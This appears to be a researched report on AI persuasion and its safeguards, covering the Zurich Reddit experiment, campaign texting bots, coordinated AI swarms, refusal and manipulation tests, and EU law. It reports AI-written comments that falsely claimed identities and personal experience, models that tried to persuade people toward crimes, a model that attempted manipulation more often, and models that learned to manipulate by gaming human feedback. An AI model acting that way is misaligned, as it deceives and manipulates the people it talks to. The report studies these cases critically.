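Most studies of AI persuasion use paid volunteers who know they are in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were being studied. The team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta".

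The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. The personalised kind used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their earlier posts. For every post the software generated 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
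|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained to match the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People on the forum | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal details added about one point. If the three groups were of similar size, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against tailoring.

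The gap between AI and people is much larger, but the comparison favours the AI because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. In a fairer comparison with individual users' records, the personalised comments still did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. However, the team dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they were later deleted. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

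Some of the success may have come from lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 43% of them, the writer claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which language models don't have. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and checked only samples by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The release doesn't show which comments belonged to which group, and nobody has measured whether the false claims made the comments more persuasive.

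The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for violating the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

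Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum would no longer trust that they were arguing with humans. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which required no deception.

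The university at first defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The team had also falsely told its profiling software that the users had consented. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

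The researchers reasonably argued that a live test would reveal more than downloaded discussions, which can't show whether a new argument would have changed the poster's mind. But they could have kept the experiment secret from participants while telling the moderators, who say they readily help researchers who ask first. The deception also weakened the result, because the delta rates don't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented life stories.

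### Campaign bots that text back

By 2026, US campaigns were legally, and perhaps openly, using agents to talk with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes new texting services in which a human usually writes the first message and an AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI answers questions in the candidate's voice or on the candidate's behalf and records what the voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages.

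One company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Between 5% and 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those who reply continue for ten or more texts. A competitor, Convos, had signed up about 50 campaigns and was aiming for more than 100.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day and that some try to change voters' minds. Its main example is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots to help voters feel heard.

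The companies report how many people talked to the bots, but not how many changed their vote. There is some evidence that the bots could change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments, including some with petitions, in which conversations with an AI had sizable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. But participants in an experiment have agreed to the conversation, while at least nine in ten voters ignore the text message. If each of 30,000 conversations made someone 3 percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate, the gain would be 900 votes, spread over all the company's clients. The information the bots collect may be worth more to a campaign than those votes.

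Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks using generative AI to talk to voters is unethical and that a bot should at least identify itself immediately, which only some states require by law. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, fears that a bot will give false information or that someone will goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

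### Agents posing as a crowd

A persuader with many agents can also make an opinion look popular. People go along with a majority partly because they want to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth, and almost never got it wrong when alone. When everyone else in the room, all of them actors, gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it about a third of the time. When one actor answered correctly, most of the effect disappeared.

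Agreement is also evidence. If ten people reach a conclusion independently and each is right 60% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If one such person runs all ten accounts, the agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and if that person would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the odds don't change. Someone who mistakes the accounts for independent people will be far too confident, even though their reasoning is otherwise sound.

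Small signals of agreement can influence people. In a 2013 experiment on a news-sharing site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments one false upvote. This raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average, but users corrected false downvotes.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, argue that AI makes false crowds much more dangerous. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that:

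- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen,
- need little human supervision,
- can operate across several platforms.

They cite the Smallville paper as one of the advances that make this possible. A swarm could spread a message among people much as Smallville's agents spread news of the party, with each account rewording it to fit the style of the community it had joined.

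Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same time, which gave them away. A swarm could vary its wording and timing, try many versions of a message and keep those that spread. Schroeder and colleagues worry most that swarms would create a "synthetic consensus", in which an opinion seems to have support in groups that normally disagree. They also describe swarms that harass a journalist until she withdraws from public life, or fill the web with false text for future AI models to learn from. They say Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, already seems to publish text for this purpose, since its pages attract few human readers.

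The paper presents most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, distinguishes between ordinary botnets, invented personas that people still largely direct, and true swarms. It finds that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proven that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

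Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals, and writes messages for artificial personas that adjust to people's responses. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. GoLaxy had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders.

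The profiles are evidence of preparation. The documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election, which would mean GoLaxy had used the system. GoLaxy denies this, and a company may exaggerate in its own papers what it has delivered. There is no public evidence that it ran a campaign in the United States. The documents don't measure whether anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan changed their mind.

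### Reach, detection and effect

Past influence campaigns give reason to doubt that crowds of fake accounts achieve much. The best-studied is the campaign Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues, whose 2023 study Schroeder and colleagues cite, found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. Those users were mostly strong Republicans, whom the campaign had little need to persuade. The study found no detectable effect on opinions or voting.

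AI makes posts easier to write but doesn't by itself give them readers. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of covert operations that used language models to produce comments and fake personas but still failed to attract much of an audience. Agents can avoid this problem by joining existing conversations. The Zurich accounts needed no followers, because they answered people who had asked for arguments. Few places online invite arguments in this way, though, and a campaign that has to build up its own accounts still has to find readers.

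Detection is harder to judge. The Zurich team reports that in four months no user suspected that AI had written its comments, although the forum's rules against accusing others of bad faith may have kept some users from voicing suspicions. The 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared together. The experiment showed that single agents can pass as people, but it did not test whether a coordinated group can. Accounts that keep supporting one another leave a pattern that unconnected accounts don't. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could learn to imitate the pattern of a real grassroots movement, and they expect a lasting arms race.

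They also dispute what the 2016 result implies. The Russian campaign aimed to spread distrust as well as to win votes, so a study of opinions and turnout could miss part of its effect. It also relied on paid staff, who could not hold thousands of conversations or revise every message overnight. Experiments support the point about conversations, since talking with AI has moved opinions far more than reading a message does. The point about distrust is harder to test, but it implies that if exposing a swarm also spreads distrust, its operators gain something even when they fail to persuade anyone.

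A real swarm's effect would be hard to measure. If it worked slowly across a whole community, researchers would have no comparable unexposed group, and a shift of a point or two over a year would look like an ordinary change in public opinion. The lack of evidence that false crowds change minds is therefore less reassuring than a good experiment that found no effect, but it does not support the larger fears either.

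## Safeguards that developers and platforms can apply

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior", the 2023 paper that introduced the Smallville simulation, warns about tailored persuasion and suggests safeguards. It recommends that platforms hosting generative agents keep an audit log of inputs and outputs. It also says that agents should disclose that they are computer programs, and that developers should make sure agents behave appropriately, for example by not returning a user's confession of love. Building the system took about a year, and the paper suggests that this effort may deter some imitators.

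### Audit logs

Logs are most useful after a suspicious message turns up. If thousands of pensioners receive the same false warning about their bank, a host can search its logs for the wording and find the account used to write or test it. The Smallville researchers conceded that a log can't prevent misuse, but thought the risk of exposure would deter some people.

Misuse is much harder to find before anyone complains, especially when users are testing messages on simulated people. The logs show what a user asked, but not why. A health agency that tests a false rumour to find the best rebuttal may leave the same log entries as someone who plans to spread the rumour. Testing a manipulative sales message can also look like ordinary market research.

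Suppose a host runs a million message tests a year, and 100 of them serve a disinformation campaign. An automatic filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would read about 112 flagged tests for every real case they found. The same problem arises whenever a rare misuse resembles a common legitimate use. Reviewing whole accounts should help, because a campaign is easier to recognise when the same account tests rumours and writes posts for hundreds of invented people.

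People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch logging off, so logging will catch careless persuaders more often than careful ones.

Logs also create a new store of personal data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated participants from interviews in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and their software put the whole transcript into every prompt. Their later simulations ask at most four survey questions per prompt, so a complete log of 177 questions would hold at least 45 copies of the same private conversation.

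A host could store the transcript once and log only a reference to it. That wouldn't help with a companion agent like Ruth's, because the conversation itself is the sensitive part. Deleting old logs limits what a leak can expose but destroys the evidence of a campaign that works over several months.

### Disclosure

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI matters only when an agent talks to them. This safeguard doesn't apply when a campaign tests its messages on simulated voters, because real voters never interact with those agents.

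Disclosure probably does little to prevent attachment. The Smallville researchers noted that people may attribute feelings to agents they know to be programs. Users of companion apps know the companion is software, but emotional appeals still keep them from leaving. Diamond and Banerjee add that there has been little attention to how to implement disclosure reliably or whether it works. Disclosure leaves users to protect themselves, and they may ignore or misread the warning. Developers also lack an objective test for when an agent's behaviour has become too humanlike.

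Ruth can't tell from an "AI" label whether the agent is meant to provide companionship or keep her subscribed, which matters more to her than knowing it is an AI. She also can't tell whether someone first tested the agent's arguments on a simulation of her.

Social media platforms have to find false crowds themselves, because an operator who wants to fake a crowd won't label its accounts. If ten accounts that praise a candidate all carried a label naming the same operator, readers would give their agreement little more weight than one person's. A platform can look for false crowds even if the operator uses an open-weight model, because it can still see when accounts joined, what they post and which other accounts they support.

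Diamond and Banerjee suspect that looking for scams and misinformation in general may work better than looking for AI. That seems right for coordinated accounts, since ten accounts secretly run by one owner mislead readers whether a person or a program writes the posts.

### Models that refuse to persuade

Developers can test whether a model behaves appropriately more easily now than in 2023. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, instructed models to persuade someone of a given claim and counted how often the models tried. The claims ranged from harmless matters of taste to support for terrorism. The test doesn't measure whether the attempts would convince anyone, because trying out such messages on people would be unethical.

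An earlier round of testing in August 2025 found a gap in safety training. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried in almost none of these cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly all of them, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%. With plainer instructions, Gemini 3 Pro still tried in 75%. It tried in about 90% when set to low reasoning and 25% when set to high. Kowal and colleagues found no steady trend across successive Gemini versions. All these models now have successors, but the results show that developers can get refusal rates close to 100% on extreme topics and lose them again in the next release.

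Most tailored persuasion is about ordinary topics, where refusing would be unhelpful. For example, few people would want a model to refuse to write a pharmacy's refill reminders, even though some could be manipulative. Even when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time.

Message testing may not trigger a refusal at all. The model plays the listener, so nobody asks it to persuade anyone.

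### The filter in Smallville's code

Smallville's code contains a safeguard that the researchers did not include in their list of remedies. According to Diamond and Banerjee, the code uses the language model to score how much a user's message treats the agent as human. If the score is above a threshold, the software rejects the message and displays a notice that attributing human agency to an agent is inappropriate.

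Diamond and Banerjee find this safeguard too simple. It depends on the model's ability to recognise harmful messages of this kind, an ability that nobody has tested and that will vary from model to model. Users can also ignore the warning or reword the message.

The filter is also aimed at the wrong person if the goal is to prevent manipulation. It might reject a message in which Ruth calls the agent her only friend, but accept a request to rank ten slogans by how a simulated voter reacts to them. Rejecting Ruth's message might keep her from growing too attached to the agent, or it might just hurt her when she already feels low.

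Outsiders could also take over an agent, and one that has talked with Ruth for months stores much of the information a fraudster would want. Diamond and Banerjee suggest that an agent should need a person's separate approval before it gives out sensitive information or uses sensitive services. Developers could also isolate agents from one another so that a hijacked agent can't take over others. Diamond and Banerjee would rather not use generative agents at all where a hijacking would be dangerous. Storing less information would also help, but it would make the agent a worse companion.

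### The effort barrier

Public code soon ended the hope that a year's work would deter imitators. The Smallville researchers put their code online in August 2023, a few months after the paper. The code for simulating people from interviews is also public, including the AI interviewer. Open-weight models now simulate people nearly as well as the best commercial ones, so an imitator doesn't need an account with a developer either.

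Coding agents have reduced the remaining work. Park and colleagues wrote their original analysis scripts by hand, but when they repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code revised and extended the analysis code and checked the results under their supervision. A competent programmer with such a tool could probably build a small version of Smallville in days or weeks, mainly because the design already exists.

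A rough calculation shows how far the price of running the agents has fallen since Smallville, whose two simulated days cost thousands of dollars. In 2023 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, so a bill of $2,000 would have paid for about a billion tokens. GPT-5 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, cost $0.05 per million tokens of input and $0.40 per million tokens of output. If nine-tenths of the billion tokens were input, the cost would be

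900 × $0.05 + 100 × $0.40 = $85

This leaves out any hidden reasoning by the newer model, which would add to the output. Later simulators also run many agents at once, which saves time.

Testing messages is cheaper still. If 1,000 simulated voters each read 100 messages, with about 1,000 tokens per prompt and a very short answer, the 100,000 prompts would cost a little over $5 at the same prices. Including a two-hour interview in every prompt would bring the cost nearer to $50. Testing 100 presidential messages on real people, at the size calculated earlier, would cost about $300,000. A model this small might predict reactions less well than a large one, but even a model that costs fifty times as much would be far cheaper than the live test.

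A lack of money or programming skill therefore no longer does much to stop someone from using simulated agents for persuasion. Persuaders still have to find people who will read the message, and they need data about a specific person to simulate that person.

### Who controls the data

The interview study has unusually strict rules for its data. Park and colleagues spent more than six months developing the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the simulations might show how they would behave in specific situations, and that other researchers might receive the data only for academic purposes. They replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from an interview than current ones could.

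Participants can withdraw whenever they like. The researchers promise to honour deletion requests, as best they can, for 25 years. They also promise to tell participants about advances in AI that affect their privacy.

The plan in 2024 was to let approved researchers put new questions to the simulated individuals. Safeguards would include audits of how researchers used them and a ban on commercial use, modelled partly on the rules for banks of genetic data. The current arrangement is described in narrower terms:

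| Material | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Code, study materials and aggregate results | Anyone |
| Individual answers to the surveys, games and experiments, without names | Researchers who apply, for academic use |
| Demographic details and the simulations' answers to the same questions | Researchers who apply, for academic use |
| Interviews and the simulations built from them | Not released publicly, and never for commercial use |

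These limits also apply to the researchers' company, Simile. Stanford holds the data, and the terms of consent allow only academic research.

Withholding the interviews protects privacy more than it prevents simulation. Survey answers alone predicted people's other answers about as well as interviews did, so a researcher with the survey data could build simulations of similar quality. But a persuader would still need a person's name to know where to send the message. Interviews are more likely to reveal who someone is, because a life story can identify a person even after the software has replaced their name.

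People can withdraw from a simulation most easily when their personal data stay in a file that the software copies into the prompt. Deleting the file then ends the simulation, provided no copy remains in a log. Removing someone from a model fine-tuned on their answers is harder. Developers may have to retrain the model without those answers, and they can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

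### Should people be able to refuse?

Consent rules like these protect study participants. Simulations can also be built from public interviews, posts or customer records, which raises the question of whether people who were never asked should be able to refuse to be simulated.

A general right to refuse to be simulated would be hard to justify, because people predict one another all the time. A negotiator doesn't need permission to rehearse with a colleague who plays the other side, and a journalist doesn't need it to ask how the president will react to a new law.

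A detailed simulation of a person can produce answers to questions that the person would refuse to answer. Those answers may also be wrong, and people can't correct a simulation they don't know about. People who think the harm lies in this intrusion will want consent before anyone builds the simulation, while those who think it lies in how the answers are used will want limits on use instead.

If people could refuse to have their own words and survey answers included in the prompt, the simulation would have little more than a demographic stereotype to work from. A company could still make predictions about them from their age and political party, or from what similar people have said.

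A company can respect a list of refusals only if it knows whom it is simulating, so a seller of anonymised twins would have to identify people in order to leave them out. If many privacy-minded people refused, simulated populations would also represent them badly.

A narrower right looks more workable. Companies would need a private individual's consent to build a lasting simulation of them from their own data. Consent to research would not cover persuasion. People could still try to predict what a public figure, such as a president, will do.

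### Usage policies and banned accounts

Developers of commercial models also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid impersonation, election interference and all political campaigning. In August 2025, Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on campaign content to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Anthropic's rule better reflects the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, but it is harder to apply because staff have to judge whether a message is deceptive. OpenAI's rule is simpler, but it also forbids honest campaign uses, such as a candidate testing a leaflet.

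Both companies publish reports about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, in May 2024, described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The operations used OpenAI's models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles, and OpenAI found that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on social media, a case much closer to a crowd of generative agents. Claude wrote in each persona's voice and decided when the persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral.

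These reports show that developers can find misuse by examining activity on their own systems, but not how much they miss. A ban also stops only one account, and the operator may continue elsewhere. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in the West. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the ban removed the programming help but left the tool working.

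### Thresholds for manipulation

Usage policies apply once customers have access to a model, but some developers also test how manipulative a model is before they release it. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests for such manipulation, some with human participants.

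Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what Google calls an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with people. The change must also be reasonably likely to add to harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, Google would have to add safeguards, such as account monitoring or user verification, and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

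The wording fits an agent that talks to its target, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that only helps choose the message, because the recipient never interacts with the model. Another gap is harm that falls short of severe. The 2026 version adds lower levels for weapons and AI research, meant to catch significant risks earlier, but none for manipulation, so fraud against a few hundred lonely people might never count.

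Google may also take competitors into account. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. This is true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, safeguards fall to the level of the least careful developer's.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons since 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion and limited the tracked risks to those that meet several conditions, including that the harm is instantaneous or can't be remedied. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for model behavior and its investigations of misuse. Google also expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly, but concludes only that developers don't need the most expensive protection against model theft.

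Measuring how persuasive a new model is before release seems worth the effort, even if persuasion is not a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has a point that manipulation usually leaves time to respond, but investigators can respond only to campaigns they notice, and developers can't tell from a usage policy whether a new model is twice as persuasive as the last one. Google already takes such measurements, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation alongside those of weapons and cyberattacks.

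### What the manipulation tests found

Google DeepMind (2026) separates how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. According to an automatically generated summary on endigest, the company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The models manipulated most when instructed to, and were least successful on health. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so a single overall score could hide, for example, that a model that is bad at changing minds about medicine is good at changing them about investments.

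Google applied the tests to Gemini 3 Pro and reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model tried to manipulate more often than earlier ones, but that there was no evidence it succeeded more often. In the same results, the odds that people changed their beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the uncertainty was so large that the difference was not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more effective and that Google tested too few people to confirm it.

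That is a reasonable best guess, though a weak one. More generally, a smaller test is more likely to find nothing, so "no evidence of an increase" is little reassurance unless the test was large enough to detect one. Such a test needn't be huge. If 5% of people reversed their opinion after talking with the older model, testing about 500 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

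Google has continued the tests with newer models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation and includes independent testing. But its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cyberattacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Measuring how well safeguards stop people from using a model to manipulate others has received less attention than measuring how manipulative the model is.

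### Matching safeguards to routes

Several of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. According to Google's framework, releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove safeguards trained into it or deployed with it. The table's entries for logs, refusals, filters, usage policies and thresholds are therefore written for models that run on the developer's or host's own system.

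| Safeguard | Testing messages | Simulating one person | Agent talking to its target | Agents posing as a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Weak, because misuse resembles market research | Some help if the prompts contain a real person's data | Useful evidence, but logs store private conversations | Useful if many accounts run through one host |
| Disclosure | None | None | Reveals that it is an AI, but not its goal | Strong in principle, but operators won't comply |
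| Refusals | Rarely triggered | Rarely triggered | Helps with extreme topics | Helps with extreme topics |
| Smallville's query filter | None | None | May limit attachment, but easy to get around | None |
| Effort and cost | Almost gone | Obtaining the data is still hard | Low for the software | Finding readers is still hard |
| Control over personal data | Little, since demographic details may be enough | Probably the strongest safeguard | Limits what the agent knows at the start | Little |
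| Usage policies and bans | Depends on noticing the purpose | Depends on noticing the purpose | Can stop an account once someone detects it | Has stopped some known operations |
| Manipulation thresholds | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Covered if the harm is severe | Covered if agents talk to people and the harm is severe |
| Account checks by social media platforms | None | None | Some help on the platform itself | The main defence against open-weight models |

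## Laws on manipulation, profiling and disclosure

Developers can drop a ban on manipulation from their own usage policies, but they can't opt out of laws, and regulators can demand to see their files. However, most of the laws that affect generative agents govern messages or conversations that reach a person. Few rules except those on personal data apply to a persuader who first rehearses in private on simulated people.

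The main laws were at different stages in December 2026:

| Law | Subject | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation by AI | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people about AI and marking its output | Since 2 August 2026, with one later deadline |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | AI meant to influence elections | From 2 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data in the EU | Since May 2018 |
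| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Targeting of online political ads | Since 10 October 2025 |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | Since 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | From 1 January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | Humanlike AI services | Since 15 July 2026 |

### What the EU bans as manipulation

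Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
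3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

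A subliminal technique might flash an image too briefly for anyone to notice. The guidelines describe manipulation and deception much as Akbulut and colleagues do, and their examples of manipulation include highly persuasive messages tailored using someone's personal data. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation or deception. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because they can game human feedback during training, as the small Llama model did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A developer could not excuse such a model by saying that the aim was only to satisfy users, but the developer may escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions.

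For the third condition, authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. That test could miss a message that is written for one person and might not affect anyone else. The European Commission therefore allows authorities to consider the specific individual when manipulation is very personalised.

The fourth condition, harm, excludes the most cases. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Under them, it matters how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A changed vote doesn't obviously belong on that list, so the ban probably covers few political messages. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

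The first section left open whether a message is manipulative if every sentence is true but the sender secretly chose it by simulating the recipient. Under the guidelines, people's unawareness of a technique is a sign of manipulation, and even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, but personalised advertising is legitimate in itself. Secrecy alone is unlikely to be enough for a violation, since an authority would still have to show an impaired decision and significant harm.

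Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The system must again materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but nobody has to show that it impaired their ability to decide. The European Commission says loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still break the general ban on manipulation.

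### Disclosure without proof of harm

Article 50 of the AI Act is easier to enforce, because it applies whether or not anyone comes to harm. Developers must design systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. AI-generated audio, images, video and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt from the visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

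The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the starting date for these duties. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that developers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark. Newer systems had no grace period.

Article 50 doesn't cover message testing. If a copywriter writes a slogan and a company tests it on a million simulated voters, the slogan needs no mark or label.

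### Profiling and sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as someone collects or uses data about an identifiable person, which can be long before anyone writes a message. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. The European Commission cites a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German company, was profiling people. SCHUFA predicted whether they would repay a loan by comparing them with others who had similar characteristics. Simulating a real person is the same kind of prediction, although it can cover many more questions.

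Profiling is legal if the company has a valid ground for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. A company usually needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, which include health, religion and political opinions. There are a few exceptions, such as information that people have clearly made public themselves.

A company that obtains someone's data from another source normally has to tell that person within a month. Anyone can object to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Choosing which ad someone sees will rarely have such effects.

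### Are a simulated person's opinions personal data?

If a company simulates Ana, a real customer, and records that she would probably vote Green, that prediction is almost certainly personal data under the GDPR, even if she has never stated her preference and the prediction is wrong. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about a candidate's exam script, the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to the person. Both the content and the purpose link the prediction to Ana, since it describes her and the company plans to use it to decide what to send her.

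Austria's postal service used much simpler technology than generative agents to estimate people's party preferences from social and demographic data. A man sued because he was upset at being linked to a particular party, and Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing that estimate. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that he could claim compensation for distress even if it was not serious, but that he had to prove he had suffered it.

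An inferred opinion can also be sensitive data. In 2022 the court applied the stricter rules to information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. The European Union made this explicit for political advertising in Regulation 2024/900, under which sorting people by presumed political or religious beliefs uses sensitive data whether or not the classification is true.

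Simulations raise a new difficulty because they can produce sensitive predictions on demand. Ana's file might contain only her purchases, with no prediction of her vote until an employee asks for one. The stricter rules presumably apply from that moment at the latest. If they applied earlier, merely because a model could infer her politics from her shopping, nearly every detailed customer file would be sensitive.

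A shopper invented from census statistics is not an identifiable person, so the shopper's opinions are not personal data. An average over thousands of simulated customers is not personal data either, although the GDPR covers the individual simulations behind it. Anonymised twins are harder to classify. In 2025 the court held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Commission has proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it still had to go through the legislative process.

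Ana can ask for a copy of her data, including the predictions, and ask the company to correct mistakes. But to correct a wrong guess about her vote, she might have to tell the company how she really votes.

### Political ads in the EU

Regulation 2024/900 adds stricter rules for online political ads. Under Article 18, an advertiser may use personal data to target or deliver them only if:

- it collected the data from the person concerned,
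- that person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent,
- it does not use sensitive data for profiling.

A campaign therefore can't target online ads with data it bought from a broker. It must also ask for consent to use someone's posts, even if they are public. Parties may still send newsletters to members, former members and subscribers, provided they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

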